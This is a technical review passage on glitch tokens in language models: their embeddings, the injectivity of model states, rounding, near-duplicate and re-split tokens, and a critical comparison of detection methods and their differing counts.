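These layers may not reflect how GPT-J organizes its concepts. A similar prompt with nothing between the quotation marks also produced "A person who is a member of a group", so this may be the model's answer when it has no word to define. Normalization also makes the pattern harder to interpret, because the network's layers don't receive a vector's original length. Watkins doubted that normalization was enough to explain the pattern, and in *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024) he wrote that none of the suggestions so far amounted to an explanation.

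He found similar definitions for some glitch tokens in GPT-3, such as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture" for " SolidGoldMagikarp". He took this as a sign that such tokens also lie at unusual distances from the centroid in GPT-3, but the empty prompt weakens that inference. The model could give a token a generic definition simply because it has learned nothing about that token, wherever the embedding lies.

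### Crowding in the trained vocabulary

Another way to describe a crowded region is to measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Along a line, doubling the distance from a token doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it multiplies the number by 4, and in *d* dimensions by 2ᵈ. If a token has 10 neighbours within some distance and 80 within twice that distance, the *local dimension* around it is 3, however many numbers each embedding contains.

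According to the *manifold hypothesis*, the tokens lie on a smooth surface within the larger space, with the same local dimension everywhere. Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested this in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) on models including Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The test rejected the hypothesis around word fragments such as "uddled" and "subsequ", but also around many ordinary words, including "Georgia", "Environmental", "reckless" and "wins". Ordinary tokens can therefore have irregular neighbourhoods too, and a map of the glitch tokens would miss most of these neighbourhoods.

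Only a very small part of GPT-J's vocabulary is packed as tightly as its glitch tokens. The 28 tokens closest to the centroid, 0.06% of the vocabulary, are at most 0.13 apart, less than a tenth of the usual distance between two tokens. About 1,000 tokens, or 2%, are less than 0.9 from the centroid, and nearly all the rest are between 0.9 and 1.1 from it. In GPT2-xl, the glitch tokens lie far outside the main group. The position of glitch tokens therefore indicates how a particular model treated its untrained tokens, but is little evidence of how densely it packs the words it has learned.

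Token frequency also affects the embeddings of the rest of the vocabulary, but more gradually. In GPT-2 Small and several other models, a token's position along a certain direction in the embedding space correlates at about 0.9 with the logarithm of its frequency.

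## Does the model treat distinct tokens as one?

A model treats two tokens as identical only if swapping them never changes any number it computes. Researchers have searched billions of prompt pairs for such a case and found none. However, a model can give the same answer to two prompts when its internal states differ, and rounding can erase the difference between long, repetitive prompts. The only study to compare the activations of glitch tokens and ordinary tokens found that those of glitch tokens were more scattered, so glitch tokens do not seem to collapse into a single "unknown" state.

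### Different prompts, different states

A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost certainly holds for a standard language model. The input here is a prompt, and the output is the final vector *h* at its last position. The proof has four steps:

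1. The model consists of smooth operations, so the squared distance between two prompts' final vectors is a smooth (more precisely, *real-analytic*) function of its parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it.
2. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some parameters separate the two prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, it is enough to switch off the layers, so that *h* contains only the last token's row and its position. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position.
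3. Random starting parameters therefore separate the two prompts with probability 1.
4. A step of gradient descent does not squash a whole range of parameter values into a single point, so training does not lead the model into the thin set either.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and the final vectors of two prompts differ by θ² − 2θ. The vectors coincide only if θ is 0 or 2, which a random starting value will not be. If the training loss is θ²/2, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 turns θ into 0.9θ, and still only two starting values make the vectors coincide. A learning rate of 1 would move every θ to 0 in one step, so the vectors would always coincide. The theorem excludes this case by requiring learning rates strictly between 0 and 1.

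The theorem also assumes a finite vocabulary, a limit on prompt length and starting values drawn at random from a continuous distribution. It covers gradient descent on the whole training set or on small batches, but its statement does not mention Adam, which most developers use. The theorem holds regardless of how often a token occurs. The input rows of two untrained tokens start out different and stay different if both are shrunk by the same factor.

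Two tokens with identical embeddings are the one exception that matters for vocabularies, because every layer processes them identically. Nikolaou and colleagues think an adversary would have to create such a pair by hand. One could also arise if developers added several spare tokens, gave them all the same starting vector and never used them in training, because the tokens would then get the same updates and stay identical.

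To look for collisions in real models, the researchers took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, the Pile and Python code, and compared the last-position states of all 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than a millionth apart. The table shows the smallest distance they found in four of the models.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
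| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

In a test more directly relevant to glitch tokens, they took the ten prompts with the most similar final states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each prompt in turn, and compared the resulting states. They report over 343 billion pairs per model. That
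figure fits Gemma 3 1B, but GPT-2's smaller vocabulary gives about 13 billion pairs when comparing within each prompt. Neither model had a collision. GPT-2's vocabulary includes " SolidGoldMagikarp" and the other original glitch tokens, so even the tokens clumped near the centroid of GPT2-small led to distinct states after these ten prompts.

Since the states differ, someone who can see them can work out the prompt. The SipIt algorithm does this one position at a time, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each, compared with more than an hour when trying tokens in random order. Each prompt had 20 tokens, and 10% of the prompts were random token sequences, so the test included only about 200 random tokens, too few to include many glitch tokens.

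*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are not strictly invertible, a stronger property than being injective, because their building blocks can give the same output for different inputs. For example, normalization maps (4, 3) and (8, 6) to practically the same vector. A search over arbitrary input vectors may therefore find one that reproduces a model's output without resembling the original input. This does not contradict the theorem, which compares only prompts made of real tokens.

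### The same answer from different states

Two different final vectors often lead to the same next token. In the toy vocabulary with " apples" at (4, 3) and " bones" at (3, 4), the final vector (2, 1) gives these tokens logits of 11 and 10, and the vector (2.2, 0.9) gives them 11.5 and 10.2. Greedy decoding picks " apples" both times.

ChatGPT's answer "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" therefore shows only that the model's internal states for the two words led to the same output, not that the states were the same. The theorem guarantees only that the states for two distinct tokens are not exactly equal. It sets no minimum distance between them, so a model could still behave as if the tokens were the same.

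### When rounding erases the difference

Rounding can make two states equal in practice even if they differ in theory. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that the final states of some pairs of prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. Their main example is a sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated. The proof assumes that information about a token's position fades with distance.

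The cause is that attention computes weighted averages. As a simplified example, suppose a layer averages the digits of a sequence that starts with a 0 and continues with ones. With 9 ones the average is 0.9, and with 10 it is about 0.909. With 49 ones it is 0.98, and with 50 it is about 0.9804. Many models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. 0.9 and 0.909 round to different values (230/256 and 233/256), but 0.98 and 0.9804 both round to 251/256. Later layers therefore cannot use this average to distinguish 49 ones from 50.

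Barbero and colleagues measured the same effect in Gemma 7B. When they asked the model to count the ones in a row of ones, adding another 1 made almost no difference to the final state once the row had about 50 digits. With random digits, the states stayed apart for longer but still grew closer as the row got longer. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well separated.

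Gemini 1.5, whose internal states are not public, made errors that fit this account. When the researchers gave it a row of 1s followed by a 0 and asked for the last digit, it began to answer "one" once the row reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the 0 came first and they asked for the first digit. The researchers attribute the difference to the direction of attention. Each position can't use later ones, so information from an early token can reach the last position by many routes, while information from the last token has very few.

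These results are compatible with the injectivity theorem, which assumes exact arithmetic. In low precision, some collisions are unavoidable. GPT-2 Small's final state consists of 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying one of 50,257 tokens takes about 15.6 bits, so there are more possible 787-token prompts than possible states, and GPT-2 accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens. Almost all of those prompts are gibberish, which may be why no search of ordinary text has found a collision.

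Rounding a model's weights has a different effect from rounding its states. Nikolaou and colleagues tested three models with weights reduced to 4 or 8 bits and again found no collisions. The smallest distance between final states grew, by 54% to 109% in the 4-bit versions. But they used natural prompts, not long runs of the same digit, so their findings don't contradict the results for Gemma.

The difference between two prompts disappears in these examples because the prompts are long and repetitive, regardless of how rare their tokens are. A short request to repeat a glitch token has too few tokens for averaging to hide the glitch token.

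### Perfect copies and near-duplicates

Well-trained tokens are a better test of whether a model can learn to treat two vocabulary entries as one. Vocabularies contain many *near-duplicates*, such as "now", "Now" and " now". *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens that differ only in a space, a capital letter or a plural "s". These make up 35% of Llama 2's vocabulary, 39% of Gemma's, 43% of GPT-4's and 46% of Claude 2.1's.

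The researchers first created perfect duplicates by giving each token in a 16,000-token vocabulary a twin, then replacing every token in the training text with one of the two versions at random. The twins had the same meaning and use, but the model could learn this only from the text. The next table gives each model's *perplexity*, which is *e* to the power of its average loss. A model guessing among 20 equally likely tokens every time would have a perplexity of 20, so lower is better. For the duplicated vocabulary, the researchers added the two twins' probabilities so that the models were not penalized for choosing the "wrong" one.

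| Vocabulary and amount of training text | Small model | Medium model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all of the text | 21.9 | 16.3 |
| Ordinary, 85% of the text | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| Ordinary, 50% of the text | 25.3 | not reported |
| Duplicated, all of the text | 22.7 | 16.7 |

The model with the duplicated vocabulary did almost as well as the model trained on 85% of the text, so it needed about 17% more training text to make up for the duplication. If it had learned nothing about a token from its twin, it would have had only half as many examples to learn each token from, and might have done about as badly as the model trained on 50% of the text. This suggests that the models transferred most of what they learned from one twin to the other.

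The twins' input embeddings started from independent random values, and training brought them to an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. Frequent twins ended up more alike than rare ones. Untrained tokens can also become similar, but through a drift unrelated to their meaning.

Schäfer and colleagues trained the small model further on a set of language-understanding tasks, using only one twin of each pair and leaving the embeddings unchanged. Its accuracy was 71% both with those twins and with the other twins, which it had never seen in these tasks. By this measure, the model treated distinct tokens as one, although their embeddings were not identical.

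Real near-duplicates are much less alike. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.4, and merging them into one token made the model worse. The merged token no longer distinguishes, for example, the pronoun "he" in "and he writes" from the "he" in "breathe". The last column of the table shows the results of keeping the merged tokens but adding a small learned marker to the input wherever the text had the variant form.

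| Difference the merging ignores | Share of vocabulary merged | Perplexity without merging | With merging | With merging and a marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 10% | 21.80 | 22.14 | 21.92 |
| Capital letters | 12% | 21.50 | 21.87 | 21.45 |
| Plural "s" | 8% | 21.56 | 21.82 | 21.59 |
| All three | 29% | 20.99 | 22.08 | 21.15 |

Ignoring one kind of difference did about as much harm as removing 5% to 10% of the training text, and ignoring all three did more. The marker reversed most of the harm. Two near-duplicates can thus share most of their representation, as long as the model can still tell them apart. All these models had at most 370 million parameters and were trained on English books, so larger models could handle near-duplicates differently.

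### Glitch tokens inside the layers

If a model treated all glitch tokens as the same token, its activations for different glitch tokens should be nearly identical. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) recorded these activations in chat versions of Llama 2, Qwen and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. They asked Llama 2 to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens and classed the 6,425 it got wrong as glitch tokens. They compared these with an equal number of randomly chosen normal tokens.

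They looked at each layer's *attention weights* and its small neural network. Attention weights determine how much each earlier position contributes to the current one, and they add up to 1. The neural network in these models computes two lists of numbers and multiplies them together, so that one list gates the other. In Llama 2, each list has 11,008 numbers. To plot them, the researchers used *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and kept only the first two directions.

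In the plots of network activations for all three models, normal tokens formed a fairly dense cluster, while glitch tokens were widely scattered. Attention weights also differed between normal and glitch tokens, though the pattern varied by model. In the examples from Qwen, normal tokens mostly had weights between 0 and 0.2, while those of glitch tokens were concentrated between 0.8 and 1. In Mistral, the typical values were about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens. Many of the Qwen glitch tokens were therefore alike in that attention was strongly focused on one position, but their scattered activations show that they did not share a single state.

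The scatter may partly reflect how varied the group is. A fifth of Llama 2's vocabulary failed the test, far more tokens than are likely to be untrained. The failures probably include word fragments, foreign characters and tokens that the model reads correctly but cannot write. Comparing each kind with normal tokens of the same kind would show how much of the scatter comes from faulty processing. A tight group of untrained tokens could also be hidden among thousands of other failures, especially in a plot that reduces 11,008 dimensions to two.

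The difference between the two groups was greatest in layers 19 to 31 of Llama 2's 32 layers, counted from 0. Zhang, Bai and colleagues measured this difference with the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance the values of one group have to move to match those of the other. For instance, the values 0.1 and 0.2 are a distance of 0.7 from 0.8 and 0.9. The researchers conclude that a small disturbance at the start grows as it passes through the layers. That is plausible, but Nikolaou and colleagues also saw distances grow with depth for ordinary prompts, so part of the increase may come from larger numbers in later layers. Larger numbers can't explain the increase in the attention weights, though, because these never exceed 1.

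### One text, many token sequences

If a model's output depended only on the text, it would be the same however that text was split into tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* calls this property *tokenization invariance*. If *t*₁ and *t*₂ are two token sequences for the same text and *f* is the model, then *f*(*t*₁) should approximately equal *f*(*t*₂). The two outputs can't be exactly equal in general, because the injectivity theorem applies to token sequences, and two ways of splitting the same text are different sequences.

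Instruction-tuned models come fairly close to this ideal in English. Zheng and colleagues found that these models kept most of their performance on randomly split prompts. They also tested whether the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B notices the unusual splitting. It repeated 92% of unusually split words correctly, but when asked to pick out a real misspelling from a pair that also included an unusually split word, it was right only 55.8% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The model evidently understood the unusually split words but read them as if they contained errors. The base model had similar scores, 90.8% and 48.2%.

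The base model therefore gives garbled answers because it continues a text that seems full of misspellings with more misspellings, not because it fails to understand the prompt. An instruction-tuned model has learned to reply fluently whatever the request looks like. To test this explanation, Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on instructions and responses. Given prompts split into single characters, the model wrote answers in which 79% of the words were common English words. The share fell to 7% when they removed the formatting that separates instructions from responses from the training data.

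An unusual split can even help when the task depends on individual characters. The next table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B with the usual tokens and with a split better suited to the task.

| Task | Usual tokens | Other split | How the other split works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% | single characters |
| Finding words for an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% | single characters |
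| Choosing a description of code | 68.6% | 82.9% | single characters |
| Adding and subtracting 10-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% | groups of three digits from the right |

The result in the last row occurs because Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping from the right would give "1", "000" and "000", as in 1,000,000, so the groups of two numbers would line up by place value.

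Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how models put split words back together in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They decoded the hidden states of models that had read words as single characters, and found that these states came to represent the usual token for the whole word. When they blocked attention between the characters of a word in the early layers, the models recovered fewer words and did worse on the tasks. This suggests that a model can build a word's meaning from its pieces without using the vector for the whole word, which is why splitting a glitch token into ordinary pieces can serve as a repair.

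This robustness is weaker in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages and compared their scores with those for the usual tokens.

| Model | Average loss with random splits | Average loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

In the English tests by Zheng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B lost only about 12% with random splits, roughly half as much, though on different tasks. Ghosh and Jyothi found the largest losses in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces per word. Within English, too, questions with more tokens per word were more likely to go wrong after re-splitting. This may seem surprising, since a model that usually reads a language in small pieces has more practice assembling them.

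The main comparison leaves out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. Its averages are therefore weak evidence about some of the languages that tokenizers handle worst. Further training on text split in several ways made the models more robust, and training on English text alone helped in other languages too. Models thus seem able to learn to treat equivalent token sequences alike, much as the models in the duplication experiment learned to treat duplicate tokens alike.

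### When a model's own text comes back as different tokens

Unusual token sequences also arise without anyone splitting a prompt on purpose. A model might write " nobody" as the two tokens " no" and "body". If a program saves the reply as text and later gives it back to the model, the tokenizer produces the single token " nobody" instead, so the model starts from different vectors even though the text is the same.

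Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, measured how often decoding and re-encoding generated text changes its tokens. They had three models write 1,000 texts of each length by random sampling. The table shows the share of texts in which at least one token changed.

| Tokens written | Llama-2-7b, English | Swallow-7b, Japanese | Qwen2.5-7b, Chinese |
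|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

Fewer than 0.6% of the tokens were affected in every case, but a low rate per token can still affect many texts. If each token independently had a 0.2% chance of changing, 55% of 400-token texts would contain at least one change.

Some mismatches disappear as the model continues writing. For example, a token may hold only part of a Japanese or Chinese character, which cannot be decoded properly until the model generates the rest. Yan and Murawaki found that 82% of mismatches in Swallow's texts and 88% in Qwen's were temporary in this way, compared with 9% in Llama's. Many of Llama's lasting mismatches came from markers for the start or end of a text, which the tokenizer did not restore.

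Converting a model's output to text and back into tokens can also turn harmless tokens into a glitch token. For example, if davinci-instruct-beta spelled " Dragonbound" with ordinary tokens and a user included that reply in the next request, the tokenizer would normally encode the word as the single token that the model treated as "Deity".

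## How are glitch tokens detected, and how many are there?

Published counts of glitch tokens in Mistral 7B range from 53 to 6,240, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. The counts come from different versions of the model, but they differ mainly because the tests differ. The lowest count includes only tokens that the model almost never repeats, even after many examples. The highest includes any token whose letters the model miscounts.

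Prompting a model with every token in its vocabulary is possible but slow. Most detection methods therefore choose candidates with a quicker check, such as whether a token's embedding is small, and prompt the model only with those.

### Small or suspiciously placed embeddings

Land and Bartolo work in four steps:

1. Set aside unreachable tokens and tokens that hold only part of a character, because neither kind works in an automatically written test prompt.
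2. Score the remaining tokens by how untrained their embeddings look.
3. Take the 2% with the most suspicious scores and prompt the model to repeat each one.
4. Confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% throughout.

The score depends on the type of model. If the input and output embeddings are separate, Land and Bartolo use the norm of the input embedding, because the rows of absent tokens stay small or shrink during training. If the embeddings are tied, they use direction instead, because the output embeddings of absent tokens all drift the same way. They take *n* tokens that they know to be unused, such as spare entries, and average their output embeddings:

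*u* = (*E*₁ + … + *E*ₙ) / *n*

The score of token *i* is its cosine distance from this average:

scoreᵢ = 1 − (*E*ᵢ · *u*) / (‖*E*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*‖)

A token with a score near 0 is suspicious. Suppose two unused tokens have output embeddings (−3, −1) and (−1, −3), so *u* is (−2, −2). A token at (−2, −1) then scores 0.05, while " apples", at (4, 3), scores 1.99.

Each score has a weakness. The cosine score requires someone to supply a list of unused tokens. The norm works only if absent tokens end up with smaller rows than other tokens. They did not in the first version of OLMo, so Land and Bartolo had to use output embeddings there. They also tried two ways of removing a shift shared by the whole vocabulary, which they worried might blur the cosine score. For Gemma 2B, the number of confirmed tokens changed from 3,161 to 3,310 with one correction and 2,889 with the other. Across seven models, neither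 correction was consistently better.

The three test prompts make it as easy as possible for the model to repeat the candidate token. One describes a device that repeats its input exactly, and shows it repeating the token 19 times. Another asks what the token means, after an example in which the answer begins by quoting the word. The third repeats the token several times with no other text. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and Land and Bartolo record the highest probability it gives the candidate at any of these nine positions. Spacing and quotation marks vary between the prompts because a model may otherwise answer with a near-duplicate that lacks the leading space.

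### How well the shortlist works

OLMo v1.7 is a good model for checking this procedure because the frequency of each token in its training data is available. Of the 993 tokens with the smallest input embeddings, Land and Bartolo confirmed 175. When they prompted the model with all 49,575 testable tokens, they confirmed 191, so the shortlist contained 92% of the tokens found by the full search. About 18% of the shortlisted tokens were confirmed, compared with 1 in 3,000 of the others. Scores based on output embeddings did about equally well, with 177 to 179 confirmed tokens.

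The scores also correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in the first pass through the training data. The correlation held over ten orders of magnitude, so the norm of a token's embedding gives some information about its frequency even for common tokens.

This is good evidence that the scores measure training. They predict behaviour less accurately, since 818 of the 993 shortlisted tokens passed the repetition test. Some of those tokens may still cause errors in ordinary prompts, because few real prompts contain 19 examples of the right answer. OLMo v1.7 is also a favourable case for the norm because of its weight decay.

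### Searching by cluster

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume that glitch tokens lie close together. Their method, GlitchHunter, links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides this network into tightly connected clusters. It then tests a random 5% of each cluster, discards the clusters where it finds no glitch tokens, and repeats the process with the remaining tokens until it has no more clusters to discard.

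The method can easily miss a glitch token among normal ones. If a cluster of 100 tokens contains one glitch token, a sample of five has a 95% chance of missing it, in which case the method discards the whole cluster. Glitch tokens cluster together in GPT-J and partly in GPT2-small, but not in every model.

Li and colleagues evaluated GlitchHunter on eight models. On average, 99.4% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens (its *precision*), and it found 63.2% of all glitch tokens (its *recall*). It took 73 minutes per model, compared with 365 minutes for testing every token.

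The recall figure is hard to interpret. As a baseline, Li and colleagues picked half of the vocabulary at random, which should catch about half of the glitch tokens, but they report a recall of only 39%. Perhaps their reference list of glitch tokens did not match the set of tokens they sampled from.

### Searching by activation

GlitchProber detects glitch tokens from their activations, which Zhang and colleagues observed to differ from those of normal tokens in three models. It first asks the model to repeat each token in a random 10% of the vocabulary. For each of these tokens, it records the attention weights and network activations in some of the later layers (19 to 28 in Llama 2) and compresses them to 75 numbers. It uses these numbers to train a *support vector machine*, a standard method for finding the boundary that best separates two groups, to distinguish the tokens the model failed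 to repeat from those it repeated correctly. It then applies this classifier to the other 90% of the vocabulary and tests every token marked as a glitch.

This final test guarantees 100% precision because the evaluation uses the same test to define a glitch token, so recall is the informative figure. Zhang and colleagues report an average recall of 64.5% on five models, compared with 26.5% for GlitchHunter on the same models. But their abstract also gives an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.86. With perfect precision, that would require an average recall of at least 75%, which is inconsistent with the reported 64.5%.

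GlitchProber took 89 minutes on average, GlitchHunter took 473, and an exhaustive search took 1,610. The comparison with the exhaustive search is not quite fair, because that search gave the model several tasks per token, while GlitchProber used only a repetition task.

The classifier also needs enough examples to learn from. Land and Bartolo's strict test confirmed 191 glitch tokens in OLMo, so a 10% sample would contain about 19. Zhang and colleagues used a far looser test that classed a fifth of Llama 2's vocabulary as glitch tokens, so their sample contained hundreds of examples.

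### Searching for uncertainty

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, assume that a glitch token makes the model unsure what to write next. They measure this by the *entropy* of the model's prediction,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If two tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, the entropy is 0.69. With ten equally likely tokens it is 2.30.

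Computing the entropy for a token means running the model on a prompt that asks it to repeat that token. To avoid doing this for the whole vocabulary, GlitchMiner uses gradients, much as Rumbelow and Watkins did in their search for prompts:

1. Start from one token, by default the one with the smallest embedding. Compute its entropy and the gradient of the entropy.
2. Use the gradient to estimate the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens.
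3. Test the eight with the highest estimates.
4. Move to whichever of the eight has the highest actual entropy, and start again from there.

If *c* is the current token and *g* the gradient, the estimate for a neighbour *t* is

*H*(*t*) ≈ *H*(*c*) + *g* · (*E*ₜ − *E*꜀)

For example, if the current entropy is 1.5, the gradient is (2, −1) and the neighbour's embedding differs by (0.1, −0.2), the neighbour's estimated entropy is 1.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.9. This straight-line estimate is reliable only over short distances. When Wu and colleagues let the search jump anywhere in the vocabulary, it found far fewer glitch tokens. Random starting points worked about as well as the default.

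In all ten models that Wu and colleagues tested, glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal ones. But a model can also give a wrong answer with low entropy. Given " SolidGoldMagikarp", text-davinci-002 assigned one candidate a probability of 99.99%, which corresponds to an entropy of about 0.001. A search that looks for high entropy would rank such a token near the bottom.

### The methods on the same models

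Wu and colleagues also compared GlitchMiner with GlitchHunter and with Land and Bartolo's ranking by norm. For all three methods, a token counted as a glitch only if it was never the model's top choice in three repetition prompts. The table shows how many of each method's first 2,000 candidates were glitch tokens.

| Model | GlitchHunter | Smallest norm | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 126 | 186 | 532 |
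| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of all ten models | 83 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner found 10.7% more glitch tokens on average than searching for small embedding norms, a modest gain for a method that needs gradients as well as embeddings. The norm search did better on Qwen2.5, and it was also ahead after the first 1,000 candidates on Llama 3.1, by 664 to 568. The comparison may slightly underrate Land and Bartolo's method, because Wu and colleagues describe it as a search for small norms, but Land and Bartolo use cosine distance for models with tied embeddings, such as the first Gemma models.

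The gaps are larger in Llama 2 and Mistral. At least 346 of the 532 tokens that GlitchMiner found in Llama 2 were not among the 2,000 tokens with the smallest norms. Many of them probably received a fair amount of training, but the model still could not repeat them.

GlitchHunter did no better here than random selection. It found 19 glitch tokens in Mistral, which has at least 302 by this definition, and 2,000 tokens chosen at random would also include about 19. Li and colleagues had reported 100% precision for an earlier Mistral model, but they used a different test.

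One detection test has three tasks: repeating, spelling and counting. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework called GlitchQuiz around these tasks, with more varied prompts, and reports that it surpasses existing detection methods. GlitchQuiz assumes only that a model which understands a token can do these tasks, and nothing about where the token lies or how it is processed. However, a broader definition of a glitch token will always produce a higher count, so a higher count is not evidence of more accurate detection.

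### One model, five counts

The next table compares counts by different tests for models that several groups examined.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 or 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under 1% in three repetition prompts, 2% of vocabulary tested | 20 | 53 | 556 |
| Never the top choice in three repetition prompts, 2,000 tokens tested | 532 | 302 | 1,164 |
| Fails to repeat, spell or count, after worked examples | about 2,300 | about 1,000 | not reported |
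| Fails one plain repetition request | 6,425 | 3,058 | 11,733 |
| Fails to repeat, spell or count, on plain requests | not reported | 6,240 | 22,026 |

The first row comes from Land and Bartolo, the second from Wu and colleagues, and the third from Li and colleagues. The third row's totals are calculated from the number of tokens GlitchHunter found and its reported recall. The last two rows come from Tang and colleagues, except for the Llama 2 figure, which comes from Zhang and colleagues. The Mistral counts are for version 0.3 in the first two rows and version 0.2 in the last two. In the last column, Land and Bartolo's count is for Llama 3, and the others are for Llama 3.1.

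The highest glitch token count for Mistral is 19.5% of the vocabulary, more than 100 times the lowest count of 0.17%. For Llama 3 and 3.1, the highest is 17.2%, 40 times the lowest count of 0.43%.

One reason is that the tests differ in how badly the model has to fail. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 5% and a wrong one 60%. With greedy decoding it will always answer wrongly, so most of these tests class the token as a glitch. Land and Bartolo do not, because 5% is above their threshold of 1%. They chose a strict threshold to pick out the most reliably under-trained tokens, and they acknowledge that some tokens above it can still cause errors.

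The prompts affect the count at least as much as the tasks do. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 2, "Can you repeat the token '…' and return it back to me?", and counted 6,425 failures. Li and colleagues added spelling and counting tasks, which should have raised the number, but found only about 2,300. Their prompts first showed the model three solved examples and also supplied the beginning of its answer ("Of course! Here is the repeated string"). The model can therefore read many of the 6,425 tokens, since it repeats them when given this help.

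The counts in the first two rows are also limited by the number of tokens tested. Land and Bartolo tested only 2,540 of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, so their count could not have exceeded 2,540, far below 22,026. This limit made little difference in OLMo, where the full search added just 16 tokens. It clearly matters in Llama 3.1, where GlitchMiner found 568 glitch tokens among its first 1,000 candidates and another 596 among the next 1,000, with no sign that the rate was falling.

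Finally, Tang and colleagues include single bytes and incomplete characters, which Land and Bartolo leave out. This explains little of the gap, because only 1,473 of the 29,451 glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B were bytes or other short units that could not be assembled from normal tokens.

### Failing a spelling test is not the same as being under-trained

A model works from vectors rather than letters, so it has to learn each token's spelling from text that happens to reveal it. It can therefore fail the spelling and counting tasks even on a well-trained token.

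Several findings indicate that most tokens in the larger counts are not under-trained. Li and colleagues counted how often the tokens that failed their test appear in ordinary instruction and chat datasets. In Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instruction examples, the glitch tokens of Llama 2 7B made up 4.2% of the text. Strings that common are very unlikely to have been rare in training. Common strings that failed the test include the German word "wurden", which Llama 2 13B repeated as "werden", and "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", which Vicuna, a model based on Llama, spelled "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n".

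The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 also have the same vocabulary and training data. Li and colleagues found 1,070 glitch tokens common to both models, but put the similarity of their two sets of glitch tokens at only 34%. If rarity in training were the main cause of glitch tokens, the two sets should be nearly the same.

Model size affects some tasks more than others. The next table breaks down the glitch tokens that Tang and colleagues found in two pairs of related models.

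| Model | Fails to repeat the token | Repeats it, but fails to spell it or count its characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 10,293 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 | 5,829 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 | 24,823 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 | 14,305 |

The smaller Llama fails to repeat 17% more tokens than the larger one, and the smaller Gemma 8% more. But both smaller models have about 75% more tokens that they can repeat but not spell or count. Spelling and counting thus seem to depend heavily on the model's general ability, while failures to repeat a token depend more on the token.

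Tang and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism in an appendix to *GlitchPatch*. They reclassified the tokens under two narrower definitions, one based on repetition alone and the other on repetition and spelling. Tokens that fail only the counting task make up between 15% and 29% of the original sets, and leaving them out did not change which of four repair methods worked best. They also point out that at least 80% to 88% of each vocabulary passes the counting task, which suggests that failures have more to do with particular tokens than with a general inability to count.

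The first point is a good defence of their conclusions about repair, but it does not show that the larger sets are the right ones to count. The second does not explain what is wrong with the particular tokens. A long technical term or a string of mixed symbols is harder to count than "cat", however often it occurred in training.

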